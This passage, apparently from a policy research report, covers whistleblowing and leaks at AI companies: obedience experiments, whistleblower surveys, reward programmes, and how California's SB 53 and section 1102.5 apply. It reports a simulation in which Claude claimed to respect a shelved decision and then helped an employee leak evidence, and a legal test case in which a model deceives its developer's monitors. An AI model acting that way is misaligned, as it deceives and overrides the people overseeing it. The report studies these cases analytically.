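A company can also have a good policy and still treat critics harshly. Meta's overall score more than doubled, at least partly because it answered the questionnaire in 2026 but not in 2025. Meanwhile, it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach, against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir.

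It would help to know how many reports the systems receive, what happens to them and how many of the people who made them later left. None of the nine companies scored any points for collecting this information. The Future of Life Institute counts a low number of public leaks as one sign of a healthy reporting culture, because it suggests that the company deals with problems internally, but the number would also be low if employees were afraid to leak. An anonymous staff survey could help distinguish a healthy culture from a fearful one. The institute recommends such a survey, with at least 70 percent of staff saying they can raise safety concerns without fear.

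If internal channels work, they should prevent some leaks by fixing the problem first. A journalist who covered the Snowden documents wrote in the Transformer article that almost all the whistleblowers he had worked with tried an official channel before going to the media. He met only people those channels had failed, so his experience can't show how often the channels succeed.

### An unethical request

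Employees who have read the policy and trust it may still misjudge what they would do. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange tested how well people predict their own behaviour when someone in authority asks them to do something wrong.

*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes an experiment in which Dutch students came to a laboratory for what they thought was a writing task. The experimenter asked each of them to write a message persuading fellow students to join a study of sensory deprivation. He made clear that the study could harm participants and that he intended to hide this from them. The students could write the message or refuse, and they could also report him to an ethics committee by filling in a form and putting it in a mailbox in the laboratory.

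| | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Wrote the message | 77% |
| Refused | 14% |
| Reported the experimenter | 9% |

Of the 149 students who faced the real request in the experiment, 23 percent refused or reported it. In a separate group of 138 people asked what they would do, 96 percent expected to refuse or report it. Personality measures did not distinguish the students who reported from the rest.

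Vanity probably explains part of the gap, and another part may come from what a written description leaves out. The students in the laboratory faced a confident psychologist, had little time to think, and may have wondered whether a university would allow such a study. Similarly, an AI employee imagining that the company has shelved a safety finding leaves out things like a respected manager calmly explaining why the result is less worrying than it looks.

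In their 2017 study, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo gave 600 students in Palermo a very similar task and varied the circumstances. Students were more likely to disobey when they sat beside two actors posing as participants who objected openly and refused to write the message. In another version, students were only told that the previous student had refused. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo do not list this among the conditions that made disobedience more likely.

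If the same is true at AI companies, a nearby colleague who objects would embolden an employee more than a famous resignation elsewhere. Need-to-know rules would then prevent leaks in two ways, by limiting how many people know and by leaving each of them without allies. However, the Palermo result concerns disobedience, and refusing to write a message is easier than reporting someone.

### Which hypothetical answers to trust

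The 2012 experiment compared how many people say they will act with how many do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 26 samples, with a total of 18,781 people, to examine whether the things that make people say they would report also make them report. Personal traits, working conditions and the type of wrongdoing were all more closely related to intentions than to actions. A survey asking AI staff whether they would leak could therefore give researchers too much confidence about who is likely to do so.

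The evidence on what people actually did was thin. Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, note that each of the main results on behaviour came from only two to six studies. In those studies, people were more likely to report wrongdoing if it was serious or if their organisation's climate favoured reporting. Satisfied employees and good performers also reported more often, contrary to the popular image of the whistleblower as a resentful failure. This suggests that a company worried about leaks would learn little by watching only its disgruntled employees.

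Fischer and Gollwitzer list only correlations of at least 0.1, but a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in who reports (0.1² = 0.01). Even a factor that reliably matters may therefore be nearly useless for predicting what a particular employee will do.

In *Intention without action?*, Oelrich (2021) criticised the 2005 analysis for combining studies with very different designs. He surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared hypothetical with actual decisions in a single study. The same factors mattered in both, but fear of retaliation and compliance measures (such as a code of conduct, training and a designated compliance officer) had larger effects on actual decisions than on hypothetical ones.

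AI employees who say that the threat of dismissal wouldn't stop them may therefore be wrong about themselves. They may also underestimate how much a good internal system would help them report. The "actual" decisions in Oelrich's study are ones that people described in a survey, so faulty memory or pride could have distorted their accounts.

Research by Dungan, Young and Waytz seems to conflict with Oelrich's study on the organisation's role. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*, their participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than those factors actually did, and poorly predicted how much loyalty and concern for others would matter. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Training and a compliance officer might matter more than people expect, while other features of a workplace matter less. If loyalty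 is as important as Dungan and colleagues found, employees who believe in their company's mission may be especially hard to predict, because that belief gives them reasons both to protect the company and to expose it.

The Psychologist describes a survey by Miceli's team in which people were less likely to report wrongdoing if they thought their co-workers were afraid to report it, or that someone else would. This gives some real-world support for the volunteer's dilemma.

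### Rewards, protection and false alarms

Some researchers study whistleblowing with games played for money, because lawmakers can't easily test a reward or a legal protection on half of a company's staff. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe one such game, which Butler and colleagues published in 2020. Each organisation has a manager and employees, and the manager can break the law. If the manager does, everyone in the organisation earns money, but players outside it, who represent the public, lose money. Employees say whether they would blow the whistle if they found out. Reporting costs both the manager and the employee money.

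The set-up resembles an AI company in one important way, because employees with shares also profit when their employer takes a risk at the public's expense. Researchers can add a reward, reduce what players lose by reporting, or change what the public sees, and count how many more players report.

In this game, however, reporting does not improve the public's finances, whereas someone who leaks an alarming finding would usually hope to prevent future harm. The game could therefore measure how a reward or a penalty changes people's choices, but not the effect of the strongest motive for a leak.

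Protection may encourage mistaken reports as well as accurate ones. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose 100 employees at different companies have each seen something that worries them, and 20 of them are right to worry.

| | Accurate reports | Mistaken reports | Share that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection: 30% of the accurate and 10% of the mistaken speak | 6 | 8 | 43% |
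| Strong protection: 60% of the accurate and 40% of the mistaken speak | 12 | 32 | 27% |

Stronger protection doubles the number of real dangers that come to light. It also makes each report less believable, so an overworked regulator or reporter might start to ignore them. Whether stronger protection is worthwhile depends on how easily the recipient can tell which reports describe real dangers. A few experts could check a set of test logs fairly quickly, but they could do little with a vague warning.

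Most mistaken reports about AI would probably be honest, given how many of AIWI's respondents doubted their own judgement. The Future of Life Institute gave full marks to the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI for protecting people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. Punishing honest mistakes would reduce false alarms, but it would also silence people who are right but can't yet be certain. An employee who expects to be fired, however, might invent a safety complaint to gain protection. Requiring some evidence would discourage that employee more than one who has logs.

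### From students to AI researchers

The students in the 2012 experiment risked almost nothing by reporting. They had no career with the experimenter, no shares to lose and no contract forbidding them to speak. AI employees have much more to lose, which suggests that fewer than 9 percent would act. Going to the press is also a bigger step than sending a form to an official committee, as the students did.

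Other differences suggest that AI employees might be more likely to speak up than the students were. The students had minutes to decide, while an AI employee might have weeks to think, consult a lawyer and find allies. The students risked letting some strangers suffer anxiety and hallucinations, whereas an AI researcher might believe that millions of lives are at stake. Many safety researchers also chose their jobs because they worry about such dangers.

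The kind of pressure also differs. The experimenter asked the students to do something wrong, which may have prompted some of them to object. Managers who shelve a finding ask the employee only to carry on working, which is easier to go along with because the employee may never have to say yes or no.

The 9 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what AI staff would do, but it can illustrate how a report can be likely even when each person is unlikely to make one. If 20 people knew about a finding and each had an independent 9 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 85 percent. If, again for illustration, only one in ten of those reports went to the press, the chance of a leak would be about 17 percent with 20 people and 84 percent with 200. These chances would be lower if people influenced one another or waited for someone else to act.

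The experiment is more useful as evidence that people don't always do what they say they would. If nearly all AI researchers said in a survey that they would expose a dangerous model, the students' behavior would be a good reason to expect far fewer to do it. We can't estimate exactly how many fewer from the experiment, because that would depend on who the researchers were, how much pressure they faced and how serious the danger was.

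### A simulated leak with an AI's help

An AI model may also influence what an employee does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, the role of an assistant to a fictional Anthropic safety team. They told it to "do the right thing, even when it's hard" and led it to conflicting safety results for a forthcoming model. Claude emailed a fictional version of Dario Amodei, who replied that he had seen the evidence and decided to proceed. Claude told him that it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a fictional junior employee called Jenny, then encouraged and helped her to leak it. The simulation shows that a company's AI assistant could bring a shelved finding to someone who would otherwise never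 have seen it, which would raise the number of potential leakers without any manager knowing. It doesn't show how often a model would do this in a real office, or whether a real employee would follow its advice. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, also cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome. Anthropic called the behaviour clearly misaligned and said it should be mitigated, so future models may be less willing to help.

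## Whistleblowers in other industries

Insiders in banking, energy, medicine and intelligence have exposed wrongdoing for decades, so researchers have far more cases to study than in AI. Most of these cases involved fraud or broken safety rules and are therefore an imperfect match for leaks of alarming safety findings. But they show how people behaved when their careers were at risk, and some studies also count the witnesses who kept quiet.

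### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) aims to help governments design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. Beri and Baker drew 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists, one kept by Wikipedia and the other by the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, the researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes going through interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, organisation, wrongdoing, reports and motives.

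| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had at least partly moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| First reported within a year of discovery | At least 67% |
| First reported internally | 50% |
| Made their last report to an outside party | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
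| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |

The ranges come from gaps in the sources. Seventeen people clearly suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the retaliation rate is between 57 and 67 percent. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal. Four people received death threats.

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at what each whistleblower stood to gain. They still found a moral motive in at least 26 cases, usually alongside other motives. They could rule out every other motive in only two cases.

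The low figure for anonymity probably doesn't apply to leaks. Only four people sought anonymity: Thomas Tamm, Chelsea Manning, Reality Winner and the source of the Panama Papers. All four leaked to journalists or to WikiLeaks, and Manning and Winner were later identified. Beri and Baker also think that their lists of famous cases leave out many anonymous whistleblowers, because a named person makes a better news story. Anonymity seems to be normal at AI companies, where most of AIWI's published cases rely on anonymous sources.

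### A year is a long time in AI

In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it typically lasted about three years. The mean was about seven years because a few cases lasted decades. These periods include time before the whistleblower noticed the wrongdoing and time after the first report, so they don't measure how long people hesitated. For the 25 whistleblowers whose timing is known, the average gap between discovery and first report was less than a year.

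Even that delay could be too long for an alarming finding, given that OpenAI released GPT-4 about six months after training it. An employee who waited eleven months to report would count as prompt in this dataset, but by then the company might have released the model and used it to build the next one. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, so outsiders heard even later.

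A late report can stop an ongoing fraud but can't undo the release of a model, although it might still lead to new laws or make the company more careful next time. AI employees might also act faster than these whistleblowers did if they believed a disaster was months away. "Within a year" could mean one day or eleven months, so we can't tell from the published figures how many people would have been quick enough.

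### The missing witnesses

The study's main weakness, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that it includes only people who spoke up and whose reports succeeded. Its percentages therefore describe whistleblowers but can't show what leads a witness to become one.

Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing. Of these, 870 have moral qualms about it and 130 don't, and 10 percent of each group report it. Then 87 percent of the whistleblowers would have moral qualms, even though having qualms didn't affect whether someone reported.

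The Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012) describes a 2011 survey of US employees. Of those who had reported misconduct, 83 percent said they would go outside the company over a very serious crime, as did 84 percent of those who had seen misconduct and stayed silent.

Beri and Baker looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data. The sample is also small. Even if its 30 people had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, 17 clear cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 37 to 75 percent.

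### How much fraud employees expose

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles about each to identify who first brought it to light. The company's own management or board revealed about 30 percent of them. Employees revealed 17 percent of the other 152, more than any other group. The media and industry regulators each revealed 13 percent, and the SEC revealed 7 percent.

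Dyck and colleagues credited only whoever started the exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, whom many people think of as the whistleblower. They couldn't rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator, so their figure of 17 percent for employees may be too low.

These were only the frauds that came out, but the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how many stayed hidden. The 2001 Enron scandal destroyed the firm, which audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. Its former clients had to find new auditors and came under close scrutiny from journalists and investors.

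Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, reasoned that these companies had been no more dishonest than others beforehand. If investigators now found three times as many old frauds among them as among other companies, that would mean at most a third of frauds come to light in normal times. The paper's best estimate was about one-third, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. The true share could be lower, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

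Together, the two studies suggest that employees expose roughly four in every 100 frauds. About 33 of the 100 come to light. Outsiders or individual employees expose about 23 of those, and employees account for 17 percent of the 23. The estimate is approximate because the studies measure fraud in somewhat different ways, and it leaves out frauds that a company stopped early because an employee had complained internally.

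Researchers could use the same method on AI companies. If outside evaluators suddenly gained access to one company's records and found several shelved findings, comparing that company with others would suggest how many remain hidden. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic might eventually allow a crude version of this, although the estimate would be very uncertain with only a handful of companies.

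### How many witnesses report misconduct

Large surveys are better evidence of what an individual witness does. In the Ethics Resource Center's 2011 survey, 65 percent of US employees who had seen misconduct said they reported it. Of those who reported it, only 18 percent ever told anyone outside the company, 3 percent went outside first, compared with half of the famous whistleblowers, and 2 percent told only outsiders. About 12 percent of all witnesses therefore took their concern outside at some point (0.65 × 0.18 ≈ 0.12). "Outside" includes government agencies, so the share who went to the press must have been smaller.

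Later surveys disagree about how many witnesses report misconduct at all. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023) covers 75,495 employees in 42 countries. Kemp's *Most Unethical Behavior Goes Unreported and Unresolved* describes a Gallup survey of 21,543 US employees. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025) draws on more than 1.2 million responses from 98 companies.

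| Survey | Where | Witnesses who reported |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Resource Center, 2011 | US | 65% |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2022–23 | 42 countries | 72% (median country) |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2022–23 | US | 62% |
| Kemp, 2024 | US | 43% |
| Ethisphere, 2025 | 58 countries | About 50% |

The surveys probably disagree partly because they asked different questions. Gallup asked about "unethical behavior," which can mean anything from insulting a colleague to securities fraud, while the Ethics & Compliance Initiative grouped 26 specific types of misconduct. People may also claim to have reported something when they only mentioned it to a manager. Together, the surveys suggest that between a quarter and well over half of witnesses say nothing, even about fairly ordinary misconduct.

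The survey figures are hard to reconcile with the fraud studies. If ten people knew about a fraud and each had an independent 12 percent chance of reporting it outside the company, the simple leak formula would give about a 70 percent chance of at least one outside report. But employees seem to be the first to expose only about four frauds in 100. Some outside reports surely lead nowhere, and some arrive after someone else has exposed the fraud. Witnesses to the same fraud also don't decide independently. Multiplying a survey percentage by a headcount will probably overestimate the number of leaks.

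Witnesses who keep quiet often think nobody will act. In Kemp's account of the Gallup survey, 22 percent of them gave this reason, and 20 percent said they feared retaliation. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), based on a survey of more than 40,000 federal employees, found that whether the agency would act mattered more to employees than any unpleasant consequence for themselves. Saving lives also mattered more to them than punishment or reward.

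Their fear of retaliation is reasonable, but estimates of the risk depend heavily on whom researchers ask. About a third of the federal employees who had been identified as the source of a report perceived reprisals or threats. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative found a median of 46 percent across countries. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the named employees who exposed large frauds said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. An employee who leaks an alarming finding under their own name probably faces a risk closer to the last figure.

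### Paying people to report

The US False Claims Act lets people who reveal fraud against the government collect 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. This matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the healthcare frauds in their sample, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In three settled cases, the whistleblowers received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

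Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so Dyck and colleagues tested some other explanations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management did see more employee whistleblowing, but this didn't explain the healthcare result. Rewards also didn't seem to encourage baseless accusations, since healthcare companies faced a smaller share of frivolous lawsuits. By contrast, the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had no detectable effect, although the data covered only about two years after the law passed.

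The SEC has run a whistleblower reward programme since 2010. When a whistleblower's information leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC pays out 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026), compared with over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). A few very large cases can therefore greatly change the yearly total.

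Most people who send the SEC a tip receive no award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, of which two individuals sent about 12,000. The 48 awards amount to roughly one for every 300 of the other 15,000 tips, though most of the awards relate to tips from earlier years. Some whistleblowers delay even when they could receive millions, and the agency reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited unreasonably long.

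A reward programme like the SEC's would reward reporting to a regulator, not leaking. The SEC pays only people who submit their information to it, so an employee who gave logs only to a newspaper would get nothing. Rewards could even reduce leaks by giving people a more attractive place to take their evidence.

Whistleblower rewards that are a share of a fine may not apply to AI risks at all, because a company that shelves an alarming finding without breaking a law pays no fine. New York City's proposed rewards for AI whistleblowers have the same limitation. Even when a company has broken a law, the fine would have to be large to match the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo expected to lose. A 30 percent reward would require a fine of about $5.7 million, and a 10 percent reward would require $17 million.

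Beri and Baker recommend rewards anyway, and suggest a higher percentage for AI employees unless the fines are very large. They would keep the reward below the fine, because otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation and split the profit. They also propose an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable grounds to report, which could help employees even when no reward is available.

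Money may matter less to the people most likely to report misconduct. In the 2011 survey, 42 percent of those who had reported misconduct said a substantial reward could lead them to report outside the company, compared with 55 percent of those who had stayed silent. Rewards might therefore prompt reports from people who would otherwise stay silent, as the healthcare result also suggests. Laboratory experiments have not settled whether rewards weaken people's moral motives.

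### How AI researchers compare

AI researchers should be more likely to speak than the average witness because many believe the technology could kill large numbers of people. Danger to life was the strongest consideration for federal employees deciding whether to report, and in the Ethics Resource Center's survey, 76 percent said they would go outside the company if silence could harm people. But an AI researcher would often be less sure than these employees that the harm was real. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, while someone reading a model's logs may have only a worrying fragment.

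Researchers who can easily find another job also have less to fear. Among US employees who witnessed misconduct, 78 percent of those whose finances had improved over two years reported it, compared with 57 percent of those whose finances had worsened. This doesn't prove that better finances made people more willing to report, because people who are doing well may also have more influence at work. Employers willing to hire a critic may also be unwilling to hire a leaker. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said that his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again." Beri and Baker point out that AI is a tight-knit field, so news of a leak would spread quickly. A leaker might find work at a nonprofit or university but never again at a company training the most capable models.

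Shared concern about risk probably helps more. About 80 percent of witnesses with strong support at work reported misconduct, compared with 38 percent of those with weak support. More than a thousand AI company staff signed the July 2026 letter, so a worried researcher can find sympathetic colleagues, though secrecy rules may limit what they can discuss.

Equity, by contrast, discourages leaking. An employee who leaves or loses their job usually forfeits unvested shares, and a leak could also reduce the value of the shares they keep. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size would cost someone with $1.7 million in shares $340,000, even if nobody identified them as the source. An alarming finding might lower the price less than a fraud would, or much more if it led a government to halt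 development.

Employees loyal to their company's mission report misconduct more often because they want the company to do better, but they mostly report it to managers. In the 2011 survey, 72 percent of witnesses who shared their company's values reported misconduct, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Where employees trusted senior management, 14 percent of those who reported misconduct went outside the company, compared with 30 percent where they didn't. A devoted safety researcher may therefore raise an alarming finding sooner than most colleagues but be less likely to leak it, unless managers lose the researcher's trust by shelving it.

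Only two of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had clearly hesitated because their disclosure might harm the organisation. The sample can't show how often loyalty keeps people quiet, because it includes only people who spoke up.

Many safety researchers also believe they do more good by staying. A researcher who leaks may lose the chance to make the next model safer, and a less cautious person might take over the job. None of these surveys measures that belief, but it is probably more common in AI safety than in accounting, because some people join AI companies to reduce the danger. The belief can justify silence after each new finding, since there will always be another model to work on. A researcher who is fired no longer has this reason to stay silent, but usually loses access to the evidence too. At least 77 percent of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample made their first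 report while they still had the job.

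## Protection under California and US federal law

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where two statutes could protect an employee from being punished by the company for reporting a shelved finding. Neither statute protects an employee who gives the finding to a newspaper. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects people in any industry who report that their employer has broken the law. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even when nobody has broken a law.

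### The general rule in California

Under Section 1102.5, employers may not stop employees from reporting a suspected violation of a law or regulation, or retaliate against them for reporting it. Employees can report to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They are protected even if they are wrong about the violation, provided they had reasonable cause to believe in it.

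The statute's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, protects these reports even when making them is part of someone's job. Without this protection, a company could argue that a safety evaluator who takes a bad result to a manager is only doing routine work and isn't a whistleblower.

These claims have become easier to win. Smith (2026), a California employment lawyer, explains that since 2021 employees who win can recover their legal fees, and employees have a year instead of six months to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner. In 2022 the California Supreme Court adopted a standard of proof that favours employees. Since 2024 the law has presumed retaliation when a punishment closely follows a report, though the employer can try to rebut this. The law firm Shouse Law puts the civil fine at up to $10,000 per act of retaliation.

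The main weakness of section 1102.5 for an employee reporting an alarming finding is that it covers only suspected violations of the law, as do the laws that limit secrecy contracts. The section also lets employers enforce rules that protect trade secrets. An employee could probably describe a model's deception without revealing trade secrets, but raw logs might contain some. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials in confidence would help if the company sued over the disclosure, but it doesn't generally prohibit the company from firing the employee.

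### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53's whistleblower chapter took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as large and have extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan called a frontier AI framework.

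Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones exceed SB 53's threshold for frontier developers. In late January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one.

A later statement from Anthropic makes it less clear which of its models exceed SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Its chief science officer wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post, reports Anthropic's clarification that this includes training after the initial run, so the figure is comparable with the one in SB 53.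 A commenter on the post pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could still be above the threshold, because the statement covers only "most" of the models.

| Company | Has it trained a model above 10²⁶ operations? | Revenue above $500 million? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, according to LawAI | Yes |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Yes, according to LawAI | Probably, counting its affiliates |
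| Anthropic | Most 2026 models were below; the largest may be above | Yes |
| Google and Meta | Not publicly known in January 2026 | Yes |

A company counts as a frontier developer under California's SB 53 if even one of its models is above the law's training-compute threshold. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, so it seems to have expected the law to apply to it.

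However, the duty to report incidents depends on the size of the model. The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models. If a Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations deceived Anthropic's monitors, the company could lawfully say nothing to the state. But the whistleblower chapter covers dangers from foundation models of any size. A safety employee at a frontier developer could therefore be protected for reporting an incident that the company had no duty to report.

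By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions so that they still fit the most advanced models. Kaplan's figures strongly support a change, since a fixed computing threshold covers fewer of the models that matter as training becomes more efficient.

### Who may report a danger

SB 53 gives special protection to covered employees, meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It might also include security staff, because the chapter counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property. But a court could read the phrase narrowly, to cover only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks.

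Covered employees can report either a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

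1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some serious dangers. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't qualify, however large it is, and that hundreds of deaths might not qualify if they happened at different times and through different channels. It also worries that employees will stay silent because they can't tell whether a risk is big enough to qualify. Someone who thinks a deceptive model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster doesn't know whether a court would call that risk material, because SB 53 sets no minimum probability.

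A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. They don't have to try the company first. The attorney general also runs a whistleblower hotline. According to an analysis for the California Senate, officials must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review.

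Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who makes a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused of wrongdoing. If managers don't act on a finding and a covered employee reports it through this channel, the managers can't lawfully keep it from the board for long.

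An employee can use the channel in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe the danger or violation exists. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but weakly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished them.

### The test case in ordinary use

In the main version of the test case, the model deceives its developer while staff use it for everyday work. Suppose the company is a large frontier developer and its managers read the employee's write-up on 1 March.

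The company first has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident. The model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, it used deception to get around monitoring, and nobody had designed a test to provoke that deception. The remaining question is whether the behaviour demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The employee could argue that a model that hides its actions is already partly evading control. Managers could reply that it disguised a few harmless shortcuts in its code, which is far less serious than contributing to 50 deaths.

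If it is an incident, the company must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, which means by 16 March. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have only 24 hours to report it to a suitable authority, such as the police. SB 53 doesn't define "discovering." Managers might claim that they never concluded an incident had occurred, but that claim would be hard to defend if they had read a write-up.

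What the employee can do depends on the date and on their job.

| Date | A covered employee | Any other employee |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 March | Can report the danger to the attorney general at once | Has no missed deadline to report |
| From 17 March | Can report the danger and the company's failure to report | Can report the company's failure to a government agency under section 1102.5 |

From 17 March, hiding the incident is itself a violation of state law, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million that only the attorney general can seek in court. Section 1102.5 then also applies, so it protects a software engineer with no safety duties for a report that might have had no protection the day before. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so a court could protect them even if it later decided that the behaviour wasn't quite serious enough to count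 as an incident.

The engineer in the test case may not know whether the company has already reported, since these reports are confidential. LawAI suggests this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed one, because worried employees may otherwise go to the attorney general unnecessarily. The engineer could ask managers directly. A refusal to answer would help show reasonable cause, though it wouldn't prove a violation.

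The company may have broken other parts of SB 53 as well. Its framework must explain how it manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the company must follow that framework. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the company told the public that its monitoring works while knowing that a model had evaded it, that statement may be materially misleading. Employees can report any of these violations without waiting for the 15 days to pass.

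### The test case in a safety evaluation

Deception that appears only in an evaluation designed to provoke it is not a critical safety incident, so the reporting requirement and its deadline do not apply to the company.

A covered employee can still report the danger, because this protection applies even if no incident has occurred. But they would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific and substantial, and managers would say that the test was contrived. An employee who could show that the company had deployed the same model internally, with the same monitoring, would have a much stronger case than one who had only a surprising test result.

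Any other employee would have to find a violation of another part of SB 53. Whether there is one depends largely on what the company has promised in its framework. If the framework commits the company to restricting internal use when a test shows that a model can evade monitoring, continuing to use the model as before would be a violation. A vaguer framework is harder to violate, which leaves employees with less to report.

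A further chance arises late, when the model is public or about to be, because large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a model. Leaving out the alarming evaluation could breach this duty if the evaluation was part of such an assessment. The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit.

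| Situation | Must the company report an incident? | Can a covered employee report the danger? | Can any employee report a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception in ordinary use, model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes, once the company misses the deadline |
| Deception in ordinary use, smaller model | No | Yes, if the company is a frontier developer | Only if the company broke another rule |
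| Deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it | No | Yes, but harder to justify | Only if the company broke another rule |

### What happens to a report

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from companies but can choose whether to review reports from members of the public. The office is not on the law's list of recipients for a covered employee's report of danger, but an employee who reports a violation to it should still have protection under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

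The attorney general may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. An alarming finding can therefore reach people in government legally, without a leak, but LawAI doubts that they could do much about it. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear authority to make a company change its behaviour, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law. In the evaluation version of the test case, state officials could learn about the deception, agree that it was worrying and still have no obvious way to stop development.

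### Contractors, evaluators and the press

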